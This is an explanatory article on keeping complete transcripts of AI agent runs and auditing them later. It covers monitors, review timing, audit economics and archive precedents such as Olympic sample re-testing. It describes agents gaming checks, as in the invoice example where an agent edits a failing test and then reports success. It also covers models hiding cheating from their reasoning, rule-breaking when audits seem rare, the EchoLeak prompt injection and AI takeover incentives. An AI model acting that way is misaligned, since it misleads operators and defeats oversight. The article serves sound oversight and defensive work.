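# Complete logging and retroactive auditing of AI agent actions

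## What a complete log of an AI agent's work contains

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking actions through software tools over many steps. For example, a company might give an agent a bug report and get back corrected code. The model only takes in text and images and produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, supplies the inputs, carries out the actions specified in that text and returns the results. All of the model's inputs and outputs therefore pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator can save them all.

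Complete logging means keeping the full record of every run, rather than a sample, a summary or a count. Retroactive auditing means rereading those records later, perhaps after years, with a better reviewer or a question nobody had thought to ask at the time. Both matter because agents make mistakes and sometimes act against their instructions, and people cannot watch every step.

### One run, entry by entry

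Suppose a small firm's invoices come out a cent too high. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changed code that a colleague then looks over. The run takes under three minutes. A full record of this imaginary run might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:14:02 | Run details | Run number, exact model version, harness version, the developer's account, the agent's permissions |
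| 09:14:02 | System prompt | The firm's standing instructions: stay inside this repository, run the tests before opening a pull request |
| 09:14:03 | User request | Fix the rounding bug in ticket 412 and open a pull request |
| 09:14:09 | Chain of thought | The code probably rounds the tax twice; start with the invoice module |
| 09:14:10 | Tool call and result | Read a file, with its path as the argument; the full text comes back, 212 lines |
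| 09:14:31 | Tool call and result | Edit that file, with the old and new lines as arguments; success |
| 09:14:45 | Tool call and result | Run the tests; 47 pass and one fails, with its error message |
| 09:15:38 | Chain of thought | The failing test expects the old total; changing the expected value is the quickest way to a clean run |
| 09:15:41 | Tool call and result | Edit the test file, with the old and new values as arguments; success |
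| 09:15:50 | Tool call and result | Run the tests again; all 48 pass |
| 09:16:40 | Tool call and result | Open a pull request, with title and description as arguments; its number comes back |
| 09:16:45 | Final answer | The bug is fixed and all tests pass |

A tool call is a request by the model to do something outside itself, which here means reading a file, changing one or running a command. The chain of thought is the text the model writes to itself while reasoning. The transcript is the whole record, in order. A monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads transcripts or proposed actions and flags suspicious ones.

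A good monitor would flag the edit at 09:15:41. The old test may have had the bug written into it, in which case the agent was right to change it but failed to mention the change. Or the test may have been right, and the edit hid a real failure. The final answer is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a reviewer needs the text of both files, the error message, the lines that changed and preferably the agent's reasoning. The second explanation is plausible, since *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests.

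### Full transcripts and event telemetry

Software firms already record what their programs do, but the usual record, event telemetry, contains much less than the table above lists. It is a stream of short entries noting that something happened, when, and how long it took, without the content.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for such entries. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still a draft, assigns a requirement level to every field for a model call. The names of the operation and the provider are required. Token counts (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write) and the reason the model stopped are recommended. Messages, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in, so they are recorded only if someone switches them on, and the standard warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* includes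 a user who asks about the weather in Paris. With content switched on, the record holds the question, the name of the weather tool and the argument "Paris". The separate entry for running the tool holds an identifier, the tool's name and its type, so that entry alone doesn't show which city the user asked about.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the same split. Anthropic divides its telemetry into counters (tokens, cost, sessions), log events for each prompt, request and tool result, and traces that link a prompt to the calls it triggered. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the log event for a tool result records by default the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the size of its input and output in bytes. Claude Code leaves out the contents of prompts, responses and tool arguments unless an administrator changes the settings. OpenAI's Codex also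 leaves out prompt text by default, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026).

Under those defaults, the log entries for the two edits in the invoice run would be nearly identical. Each would record that an edit succeeded, how many milliseconds it took, and its size in bytes. A reader could see that a command failed between the two edits, but not that the second edit changed a test.

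Event telemetry is enough to answer questions about quantity and timing, such as how many runs used a model version last week, which tool fails most often, and how much it all cost. It also helps an investigator decide which sessions to read. But only a transcript can show what the content was, including whether the agent followed its instructions, whether a web page it opened contained a hidden command, and whether its final answer matched the test results. This difference matters most for questions that nobody has asked yet, because no one can go back and record an extra field for last year's runs.

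Administrators can configure Claude Code to produce logs much closer to a transcript than the default ones. One setting adds tool arguments but cuts each value at 512 characters and the whole set at about 4,000, so the log omits the end of a long command. Another saves complete requests and responses as files, but Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking (Anthropic's name for its chain of thought) from them.

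Claude Code keeps its own session transcript, but Anthropic warns that the format is internal and changes between versions, so an archive should record which version wrote each file. On long runs, as the conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, the harness replaces earlier parts with a summary. Anthropic calls this compaction. An archive needs both the original text and the summary, because without the summary a later reader will assume that an instruction was still in the agent's context when compaction had removed it.

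### What investigators need, and what the Singapore Consensus asks for

Ezell and colleagues work backwards from accidents, an approach they borrow from aviation, where investigators treat a crash as the end of a chain of causes. For agents, they look for system factors (training, the system prompt, the harness code), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent came across) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice or understand something, make a decision or carry it out, and the authors don't claim that agents think as people do.

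They then list the information an investigator would need to test each kind of explanation. The list starts with activity logs, which record all inputs and outputs of the model and, separately, of each part of the harness, such as filters and parsing code. It also includes system documentation, with a history of changes to the model and harness, and information about the tools. In their table of information needs, a user's prompt is relevant only to contextual factors, and logs of harness components only to system factors. Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps are relevant to all three kinds of factors. Default event telemetry keeps the metadata but omits most of the other information.

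Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their case study, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. A malicious email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public advisories whether the model had failed to tell the hidden command from a genuine request, or had recognised it and complied anyway. The two failures need different fixes. To tell which one occurred, an investigator would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the outputs. Nobody outside Microsoft had the full log, so the case can't show whether it would have been enough.

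Under one proposal, incident reports could include redacted logs, while developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent into use) would keep complete logs by default and show them to investigators on request.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), gives a similar list in its discussion of prevention. It came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the large AI developers. One of the ten principles in a companion report on agents is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards.

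The companion report divides the work by role:

- Agent developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. Under reasoning it includes how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Developers should also give end users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
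- Deployers should fit the logging to their own setting, protect the logs, make later changes to them detectable, and connect them to alerts.
- Where several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that hands tasks from one agent to another, should keep the separate records consistent with each other.

Under a companion principle on identity, there should be proof of which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Such proof can be hard to provide. For example, when Claude works in a shared channel through the product Claude Tag, it uses the organisation's common identity, and Anthropic tells administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify the requester.

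Bengio and colleagues also repeat Google's warning that logs need protection because they can contain sensitive parameters and user inputs, which make them targets for attackers. Google asks for intermediate reasoning to be logged only "where feasible". The companion report draws heavily on what developers have published about their own practice, so it is decent evidence of agreement on what to record but weak evidence of how many firms record it.

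### Why no employer has this for people

Employers can collect much of the same information about human workers. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, describes college administrators who read a lecturer's comments on students' essays, and managers who tracked the length of a pharmacist's appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Burger King announced a chatbot in cashiers' headsets that tracks whether they say "please" and "thank you". Office software can log keystrokes, take screenshots and review browsing histories, and some programs photograph workers through their webcams, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Your boss may be watching*.

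Such tools are common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a trade union summary, gives adoption rates of 90% in the United States and 79% on average in the European countries. These figures give little indication of how intrusive the tools are, because the OECD counts everything from software that allocates shifts to software that analyses the tone of calls. TUAC reports that 55% of US firms monitor conversations, which is more intrusive. The European figure is 6%, according to HRStacks' *Employee Monitoring*, a secondary compilation that deserves less weight.

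In April 2026, Meta announced to its US staff a plan that is perhaps the closest anyone has come to logging office workers as if they were agents. The company wanted data to train AI agents on office work. *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) describes software to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the software was to run on work-related apps and websites and capture the screen only occasionally. Even this plan would have produced something closer to event telemetry with a few screenshots than to a transcript.

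Monitoring employees on company-owned systems is generally legal in the United States, ConsumerAffairs reports, but state laws vary, and monitoring can conflict with rules on discrimination, labour organising and protected communications. In the United Kingdom, an employer needs a lawful basis, a clear purpose and a proportionate approach, as a data protection solicitor explains in ITPro's *Big Brother is watching*. The need for a clear purpose would make it hard to justify archiving everything a person read and wrote in case a question comes up later.

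Even without legal limits, an employer couldn't record all of a worker's work. ConsumerAffairs notes that monitoring software may class a worker as idle while she reads a printed document, talks with a customer or thinks through a hard problem. More cameras and microphones would capture some of the reading and most of the talk, but none of the thinking. With an AI agent, everything that reaches the model within a run has to arrive as input from the harness, so there are no printed documents or corridor conversations to miss.

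Investigators can also put an agent back in the same situation, which they cannot do with a person. Ezell and colleagues point out that investigators can reconstruct an incident if they have the complete inputs, the same model version and the same settings. They could give the invoice agent the same failing test a hundred times, or change one line of the system prompt and see whether it still edits the test.

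The comparison makes the agent's log look more informative than it is in one respect. A chain of thought is text the model produced, and it may not match the computation that led to the action.

### What even a complete log leaves out

Reasoning is the most difficult gap in the log. Some of it never reaches the operator, such as the thinking that Claude Code strips from its saved files, and the model never writes some of it down. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which written reasoning did not always reflect how the model reached its answer. They also cite an experiment in which OpenAI researchers penalised models for reasoning about cheating. The models could then keep misbehaving while hiding it from their chain of thought. A developer can therefore make this part of the record less reliable through training, without altering the log.

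Effects inside other systems are missing too. The invoice transcript ends with a pull request number, so if the firm's servers automatically build and publish the merged code an hour later, the transcript doesn't record it. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to store the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. Even then, they note, snapshots of a web browser may not reveal whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Claude Code also doesn't pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts, so a script it launches sends no telemetry to the firm's collector unless somebody configures the script separately.

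Some runs never enter the log. An employee may call the model from his own script, outside the firm's harness. Coverage inside the harness also depends on settings. A code repository can switch off one of Claude Code's telemetry streams unless the administrator has locked that setting. If the helper script that supplies the login details for the export fails, the collector receives nothing from that session until the script works again. An archive with these gaps can look complete, so finding them requires comparing the stored runs with an independent count, such as the provider's bill.

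When several agents work together, good transcripts of each one may still not form a complete log. If one agent leaves a note in a shared file and another acts on it, an auditor has to connect the write in the first transcript to the read in the second. If the second agent belongs to another company, there may be no single party that holds both transcripts. And if the agents exchange messages through a service that neither harness records in full, the instruction that explains an action may not appear in any log.

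### Before the action, soon after it, or years later

A stored transcript has no effect until someone reads it, and when they read it determines what they can know and what they can still change.

Blocking review happens before the action. At 09:16:40 the harness holds the pull request while a person or a monitor reviews it and can refuse it. Claude Code's permission prompts are a simple version. The telemetry records whether the action was approved and whether the decision came from a person, a script or a configuration rule, but not which rule. The reviewer can see only the run so far, and the agent waits for the decision.

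After-the-fact review begins seconds to days after the harness has carried out the action. By then the reviewer has the whole run and can compare the claim that all tests pass with the edit to the test. OpenAI has proposed a form of this for ordinary users, a ledger of the agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues explain that users can check the ledger without approving every step. In the invoice case, a review the same afternoon might well happen before the colleague merges the code.

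A retroactive audit is a review of old transcripts with a monitor, or a question, that did not exist when the agent made them. If the firm learns in 2028 that this model version tended to rewrite failing tests, it can search every transcript from 2026 for the same pattern, provided that it still has them. Relying on the model's provider to keep them would be risky. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they would normally store nothing. An audit in 2028 comes too late to prevent the error, because the customers have already paid their invoices, but the firm can still correct the code, refund the difference and find the other runs in which the agent did the same thing.

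## Theory: when it pays to review before, after or much later

The best time to review an agent's action depends mainly on how much of the harm people can still undo afterwards and how much more a later reviewer finds. A simple theoretical model shows this tradeoff.

### A model of the losses

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action. Part of the harm, *I*, happens at once and is beyond repair. The operator can undo the rest, *R*, if somebody finds the problem in time. Blocking review catches the action with probability *b* and then prevents all the harm. After-the-fact review catches it in time with probability *a*, but saves only *R*. The expected losses are:

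- blocking review alone: (1 − *b*)(*I* + *R*)
- after-the-fact review alone: *I* + (1 − *a*)*R*

Later review gives the smaller loss only if (*a* − *b*)*R* is greater than *bI*. The left side is the extra reversible harm that the later reviewer removes by catching more, and the right side is the irreversible harm that only blocking can prevent. Equivalently, the reversible share of the harm has to exceed *b*/*a*.

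If *b* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.9 (invented figures), later review leaves a smaller expected loss than blocking review when more than two-thirds of the harm is reversible. With irreversible harm *I* = 10 and reversible harm *R* = 90, the expected loss is 40 with blocking review and 19 with later review. With *I* = 50 and *R* = 50, it is 40 with blocking review and 55 with later review. Even a perfect later reviewer would do worse than blocking in the second case, because the irreversible harm alone is 50.

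An operator can also review actions both before and after they run. The second reviewer then sees only the actions that the first let through. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the expected loss is (1 − *b*)(*I* + (1 − *a*)*R*), which is 7.6 in the first case and 22 in the second.

Independence here means that the later reviewer catches 90% of the actions the blocking reviewer missed, just as it catches 90% of harmful actions in general. This is optimistic, because the actions that get through are probably harder to recognise. The two reviewers may also be copies of the same AI model, or may both rely on the same misleading chain of thought. In the worst case, the blocking reviewer misses everything that the later reviewer misses. Of every 100 harmful actions, 40 would then get past the blocking reviewer, and the later reviewer would catch 30 of them instead of the 36 it would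 catch under independence.

| Review | Expected loss, *I* = 10, *R* = 90 | Expected loss, *I* = 50, *R* = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Blocking only | 40 | 40 |
| After the fact only | 19 | 55 |
| Both, independent errors | 7.6 | 22 |
| Both, worst-case overlap | 13 | 25 |

Doing both reviews is still better than doing either one alone, but in the first case an operator who assumed independence would lose about 70% more than expected.

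Operators have some control over how the harm divides into *I* and *R*. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that carries out an agent's actions and lets the user undo them. For example, it might keep a local copy of an email before deleting it, so that the deletion can be reversed. Nobody can recall a sent email after a short while, so for such actions the paper proposes limiting the damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. In the model, a backup that made 40 of the 50 irreversible units reversible would cut the loss under later review from 55 to 19.

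But Patil and colleagues point out that when feedback arrives late, people and programs may already have built further work on top of the error. So *a* is the chance of finding the problem in time, which can fall with delay even as the chance of ever finding it rises.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses reversibility as one of three tests for where real-time detection matters most, along with the stakes and what the agent's design allows it to do. It classes payments, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. An action that switches off the logging or the monitor should also be treated as irreversible, even if it does no direct damage, because it prevents a later reviewer from catching what the agent does next.

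### False alarms and waiting time

The model counts only harmful actions, but most of what an agent does is harmless, and blocking review delays those actions too. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of the rest. It will then stop about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one the agent attempts. In the example, blocking reduces the expected loss from 100 to 40, so it isn't worthwhile if each wrongful stop causes a loss of more than 0.6. The operator can reduce wrongful stops by making the monitor less sensitive, but that lowers *b*.

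Reviewing actions beforehand also slows the agent. If an agent takes 300 steps and waits four seconds for a verdict on each, the run takes 20 minutes longer. Partnership on AI adds that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who handle its alerts. A sensible compromise is to apply the condition separately to each type of action, reviewing the few types that are mostly irreversible beforehand and the others afterwards.

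A false alarm in a later review wastes the reviewer's time but leaves the agent's work intact unless someone acts on the alarm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One remedy helped the agent reject the accusation by requiring it to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work. Another blocked the next irreversible tool call after a detected failure, which cut two measures of downstream damage by about 74% and worked even when the agent had accepted the accusation. An operator who sends alarms from later review directly to the agent therefore needs some blocking review of the repairs.

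### Why a later reviewer can know more

The case for later review depends on *a* being larger than *b*. In the invoice run, a reviewer that afternoon can already compare the final answer with the edited test. A week later, customers may have complained. A month later, the reviewer may have forty other runs in which the same model version changed a failing test, and an innocent explanation of all of them would be hard to believe. Patil and colleagues make a similar point about large systems, where single actions may reveal little and errors become visible only in the combined results.

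If the agent doesn't have to wait for the review, the reviewer can also do more, such as rerunning the tests, putting the agent back in the same situation, or passing a doubtful transcript to a person.

Patil and colleagues argue that checking an action's result is often much easier than checking the proposal, because people find code hard to read. They offer this as an argument for their design and did not measure it, and whether it holds depends on the task. A reviewer can see that a chart is wrong by looking at it, but a security hole in new code has no visible result until somebody exploits it, so a reviewer who checks only the result before then will miss it.

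The later reviewer in principle has at least as much information as the blocking monitor, since it could run that monitor on the same transcript, cut off at the same point. But it may miss the one step that matters in a long transcript. Experiments are needed to measure how far *a* exceeds *b* for a given pair of monitors.

### What an audit can still achieve once the harm is done

By the time the firm rereads its 2026 transcripts in 2028, most of *R* has become irreversible, so the audit has almost no value in the model. But the model covers only the harm from a single action, and an audit can serve other purposes.

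Some damage continues until somebody finds the cause. A rounding bug keeps overcharging customers every month, for example, and a leaked password keeps working. An audit two years later can't undo the earlier damage, but it can prevent more by finding the cause.

The firm can also count the other runs with rewritten tests by searching its logs. If it had kept only a 1% sample, it could estimate how often this happened but would miss nearly all of the affected invoices.

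The count affects how far the firm should trust the model. Firms give agents more freedom when their records are good, and if one in fifty apparently clean runs hid a failure, the record made the agent look more reliable than it was. The firm can then withdraw permissions from the model, and from its successors if they tend to fail in the same way, and check any work that people have since built on. If a much better monitor finds no failures, the firm has reason to trust the model somewhat more, but that monitor also misses some kinds of failure.

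The developer can also repair training. If it rewarded runs for passing tests and a later audit shows that the model cheated in some of them, it can lower the rewards for those runs or drop them from the training data. The risk is that the model may learn to hide its cheating, as in the OpenAI experiment on penalised reasoning.

Finally, an audit produces evidence that customers, insurers and courts may need to determine whether the agent, the harness or an employee's instruction caused a loss. They may need it long after the firm has replaced all three.

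### Stored logs as an option

Keeping logs is like buying a financial option. The firm pays a little now and can decide later, when it knows more, whether to audit the logs.

Suppose an archive contains ten harmful runs that today's monitors miss. Storing the logs costs 20, rereading them all costs 100, and finding a harmful run is worth 50 to the firm. In three years, monitors are equally likely to have improved enough to find six of the ten or not to have improved at all. If they improve, the firm spends 100 on rereading and finds runs worth 300. If they don't, it skips the rereading and loses only the storage cost. The expected value of keeping the logs is therefore 0.5 × 200 − 20 = 80. If the firm committed today to rereading them in either case, the expected value would be only 30.

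If better monitors could find only two of the ten, rereading would gain 100 and cost 100, so the firm would lose the 20 it spent on storage. The option's value therefore depends on how much monitors improve between the run and the audit. An archive is worth a lot to a firm that has weak monitors and good reason to expect strong ones, but a firm whose monitor already finds nearly everything gets little from it beyond the chance to ask new questions. The figures of 20 for storage and 100 for rereading may not match actual prices.

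Waiting for better monitors also lets any ongoing damage continue and makes old findings less useful. By rereading a small random sample each year, the firm could tell when a full audit has become worthwhile. It can change its mind about auditing at any time, as long as it hasn't deleted the logs.

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* makes the most ambitious forecast of improvement, which is that millions of superintelligent and trustworthy AIs will eventually help to investigate the past if nothing goes wrong first. It asks AI companies to save at least the weights of their models (the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's behaviour), and ideally the prompts and context. It ranks weights above other records because future investigators could learn what an old model tended to do by running it in many realistic situations, even without a record of what it did. That may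 be enough to judge a model's character, but the invoice firm would still need the transcripts to find out which code the agent had changed.

### Becker and Townsend on the economics of audit

The calculations so far take the agent's behavior as given, but an agent that expects an audit might behave differently. Economists have studied this question in people since the 1960s.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats offending as an ordinary choice. If an offence brings a gain *Y*, and the offender faces a probability *p* of conviction and a punishment equivalent to losing *f* in money, his expected utility is *p*U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)U(*Y*). He commits the offence if this is more than he could get by spending his time on something else. Society wants to minimise the total of the damage from offences and the costs of catching, convicting and punishing offenders.

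For an offender who is indifferent to risk, only the product of *p* and *f* matters. A 50% chance of a 1,000 fine deters him as much as a 1% chance of a 50,000 fine. The second policy is much cheaper, because a high *p* requires spending on police and courts, while a larger fine costs almost nothing to impose. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that the state should catch very few offenders and punish them very severely.

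Becker gives reasons why this fails. Offenders who like risk respond more to *p* than to *f*, and the estimates he cites for seven serious crimes in the United States suggest that offenders do respond this way. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh.

In Becker's calculation, a complete log makes a high probability of detection (*p*) cheaper to achieve and lets *p* grow after the act. If each yearly audit has a 20% chance of finding a given offence, five independent audits have a 67% chance of finding it. The log doesn't supply a fine (*f*), and it isn't clear what would count as one for an AI model.

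Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studies when an audit is worth the resources it uses. In one of his examples, a firm has raised money from an investor, who can learn the firm's true profit only through an audit. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract with fixed audit rules looks like a loan. The firm pays a set amount without being audited, unless it reports that it did badly, in which case the investor audits it. Good reports don't need an audit because a firm gains nothing by exaggerating what it can pay.

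Townsend then shows that random audits can do better still. Suppose the firm earns 100 and owes 60 in a good year, and earns 40 and owes 20 in a bad one. By lying in a good year, it keeps 80 instead of 40. If an audit takes everything from a liar, auditing half of the reports of a bad year is enough to make lying no better than honesty for a firm that is indifferent to risk, leaving aside the cost of the audit.

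An agent working for a reward has the opposite incentive, to fake success. An operator should therefore check reports that all tests pass, and if it can't check all of them, it should choose at random so that the agent can't learn which ones are safe to fake. Townsend assumes that audits never err and leaves out their timing, but errors and timing both matter a great deal for old logs. His model also requires the firm to know the odds of an audit and care about losing money.

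### Does the prospect of an audit deter an AI?

Becker's offender and Townsend's firm care about what happens to them later, but an AI model may not. An agent's run lasts minutes or hours, and a model trained only on rewards for the task at hand may have no preference about anything after the run. If so, the prospect of an audit in 2028 would give it no reason to behave well in 2026. The threat of retraining or withdrawal can deter a model only if it wants to keep its present goals or remain in use. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* says it is an open question whether models can want anything and unclear which entity people would be dealing with.

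Retraining can still correct later versions of such a model, whether or not the earlier version predicted it, but it can't prevent the first offence.

Some researchers, according to Transformer, reply that whether a model wants anything doesn't matter so long as its behaviour changes. Models learn from human writing, in which people often behave better when someone is watching, and they might copy this without caring about consequences. Experiments can test whether models behave this way.

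The most direct test is in Ozer and Nti's *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026). They gave five models 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so an honest solution could not pass all the tests. In half of the 600 runs, the instructions added that every file change was "logged and reviewed by a human auditor after the task". This notice had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing. Two Claude models never cheated, so the notice could not reduce their cheating, and DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often with it as without it. In an exploratory extension, however, the cheating rate of another model, Kimi K3, fell from 95% to 43%. Because this result comes from one model in an unregistered analysis, it is a reason to repeat the test but does not prove deterrence. The notice also stated no consequence for cheating,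 so in Becker's terms it raised *p* without specifying *f*.

Telling the agents that the specification took priority over the tests worked much better. Ozer and Nti tried this in a further exploratory condition and found no cheating in any of its 280 runs. Much of the cheating may therefore have come from unclear instructions, which an operator can fix without any threat.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes an experiment that included a stated penalty. Twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant under a rule that required suppliers to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the rule was a plain command, ten models complied every time, Mistral Small 96% of the time and GLM 4.7 Flash 83%. The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the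 fine was $2,400. Compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%.

 

The models that broke the rule behaved roughly as Becker would predict, since a small chance of a $2,400 fine costs less on average than the $2,400 saved. But the fine would have fallen on the company, so the experiment shows that some models weigh penalties on their user's behalf and leaves open whether any model would avoid a penalty to itself. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, which a reviewer could have found in the transcripts.

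Two simulation studies have conflicting results on punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which players decide how much to contribute and can punish each other. Punishment supports cooperation among people in this game, but it produced no gain among AI agents at any model size tested. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime rates fell as the stated punishment rose. The models were playing human characters, so this result shows knowledge of how people respond to punishment and doesn't establish that the models respond to it themselves.

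### Rewarding good conduct that people verify later

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes rewards in place of threats for AIs whose goals conflict with those of their developers. Ordinary training can reward good conduct only if the developer can recognise it at the time, but a promise of later payment can reward conduct that people recognise only eventually, when they have better tools and checking takes little effort.

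Under the proposal, an AI cooperates if *Cw* is greater than (*T* − *C*)*d*, where *C* is the value to it of the compensation, *T* is the value to it of an AI takeover, *w* is the chance that humans stay in control, and *d* is the amount by which its defection would reduce that chance. With *C* = 10, *T* = 100, *w* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.01, the two sides are 5 and 0.9, so it cooperates. If *d* were 0.1, they would be 5 and 9, and it would defect. The promise of compensation is therefore most useful with AIs that can do only a little to bring about a takeover.

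Whether the AI believes the promise matters just as much. If it thinks there is only a one in ten chance that humans will pay, *C* is in effect 1, the sides become 0.5 and 0.99, and it defects even in the first case. The AI would have reason to doubt the promise. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and that developers control much of what those systems see. Redwood Research suggests that companies make their commitments in public, so that later models see them in their training data, and that they stop using fake deals in experiments. It also says that people should avoid threatening AIs altogether.

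Complete logs would also be useful under a scheme that later compensates AIs for passing up chances to do harm, because an AI would need a record of having done so to be paid. But Redwood Research accepts that later compensation would not motivate AIs that care only about the next year. For these AIs, *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* proposes immediate payment for admitting that they are misaligned.

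The case for rewards given years later rests only on argument. In the closest experiment that Redwood Research describes, researchers offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept their main commitments. The experiment tested an offer made in the present, so it can't show whether a promise about the distant future would change a model's behavior.

An operator can decide whether to keep logs without settling this dispute, because neither the loss model nor the option calculation assumes deterrence. If the prospect of an audit also makes the agent behave better, the logs are worth more than the two calculations show. The results from Okamoto and colleagues suggest it is safer not to tell the agent that audits are rare.

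## Precedents: stored records examined again with better tests

For years, two fields have re-examined old records and published the results. Anti-doping bodies keep athletes' urine and test it again when laboratories develop better methods. Computer security teams keep logs of network activity and search them again when they learn what traces an attacker leaves.

### Re-testing Olympic samples

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored the doping samples from each Games since Athens 2004. It kept them for eight years at first and extended this to ten after Rio 2016, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. The storage period follows the World Anti-Doping Agency's time limit for bringing a case. The limit was eight years for London 2012 and is ten for samples taken from 2015 on, as the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012*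 (2022) explains. The testing agency, an independent body, has run the re-testing for the IOC since 2018.

The Beijing figures below come from a factsheet by the IOC (2017), and the final London figures from the International Testing Agency.

| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests during the Games (rounded) | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Samples re-tested | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found by re-testing | 65 | 73 |
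| Violations per 100 samples re-tested | 6.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the new findings from London came from a new method, the long-term metabolite test. The body breaks a steroid down into substances called metabolites, some of which stay in the urine much longer than others. The test detects the ones that last, so it can catch an athlete who stopped taking the drug well before the competition. Laboratories didn't have this test when they first analysed the London samples. Some of the late findings involved other drugs. Cao Lei of China, for example, lost her 2008 weightlifting title after IOC re-tests found GHRP-2, a substance that makes the body release growth hormone.

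Most of the Beijing sanctions came about eight years after the Games. The IOC sanctioned five athletes in 2009, after a first round of re-tests, and the other 60 between July 2016 and April 2017. The deadline for re-testing London samples passed in 2020, but legal proceedings kept that programme open until December 2022, according to a statement by the International Testing Agency (2022).

At least seven athletes competed again in the meantime and appear on the IOC's lists for both Games. Ilya Ilin, a weightlifter from Kazakhstan, won gold in Beijing and again in London, and the IOC announced both disqualifications on the same day in November 2016. But the IOC reports that the re-tests led to the suspension of 41 athletes who were eligible for Rio 2016. It also withdrew 31 London medals and reallocated 46, since disqualifying one winner can move several other athletes up.

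These figures don't show how common doping was, because the testers chose samples by risk. They considered the sport, the country, outside intelligence and the sample's condition. The samples they chose first produced violations much more often than the rest. According to the IOC's *The International Olympic Committee reanalyses further London 2012 samples for banned substances*, the first 500 or so re-tests produced 48 violations, nearly one in ten, and the remaining 2,200 or so produced 25, about one in 90.

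### From urine samples to transcripts

The Olympic results are good evidence that an archive can hold violations that only a later method will detect. They are no basis for predicting how many violations a better AI monitor would find in old transcripts, since that depends on how much monitors improve and how often agents misbehave.

The new test worked because the stored urine already contained the metabolites. Likewise, a better monitor can find only what the log recorded. The testers also looked for the substances prohibited in 2012, rather than those on a later list. Similarly, an auditor who rereads the invoice agent's transcript in 2028 should judge the agent by the instructions it had in 2026, so the archive needs to include those instructions.

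Each re-test uses up some of the stored urine, so the IOC prefers to wait until a new test exists or the deadline is near, unless it has intelligence about a particular group of athletes. A firm can copy a transcript, so it can reread it with every new monitor and give a disputed case to five reviewers without damaging the evidence. It still has to pay for the reading, so the London approach of starting with the riskiest cases makes sense for transcripts as well.

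A finding in a transcript also needs more interpretation than one in an athlete's sample. A banned substance in a sample is normally a violation whatever the athlete intended. When a transcript shows that an agent edited a test file, the edit may be a cover-up or a proper correction, and someone has to work out which.

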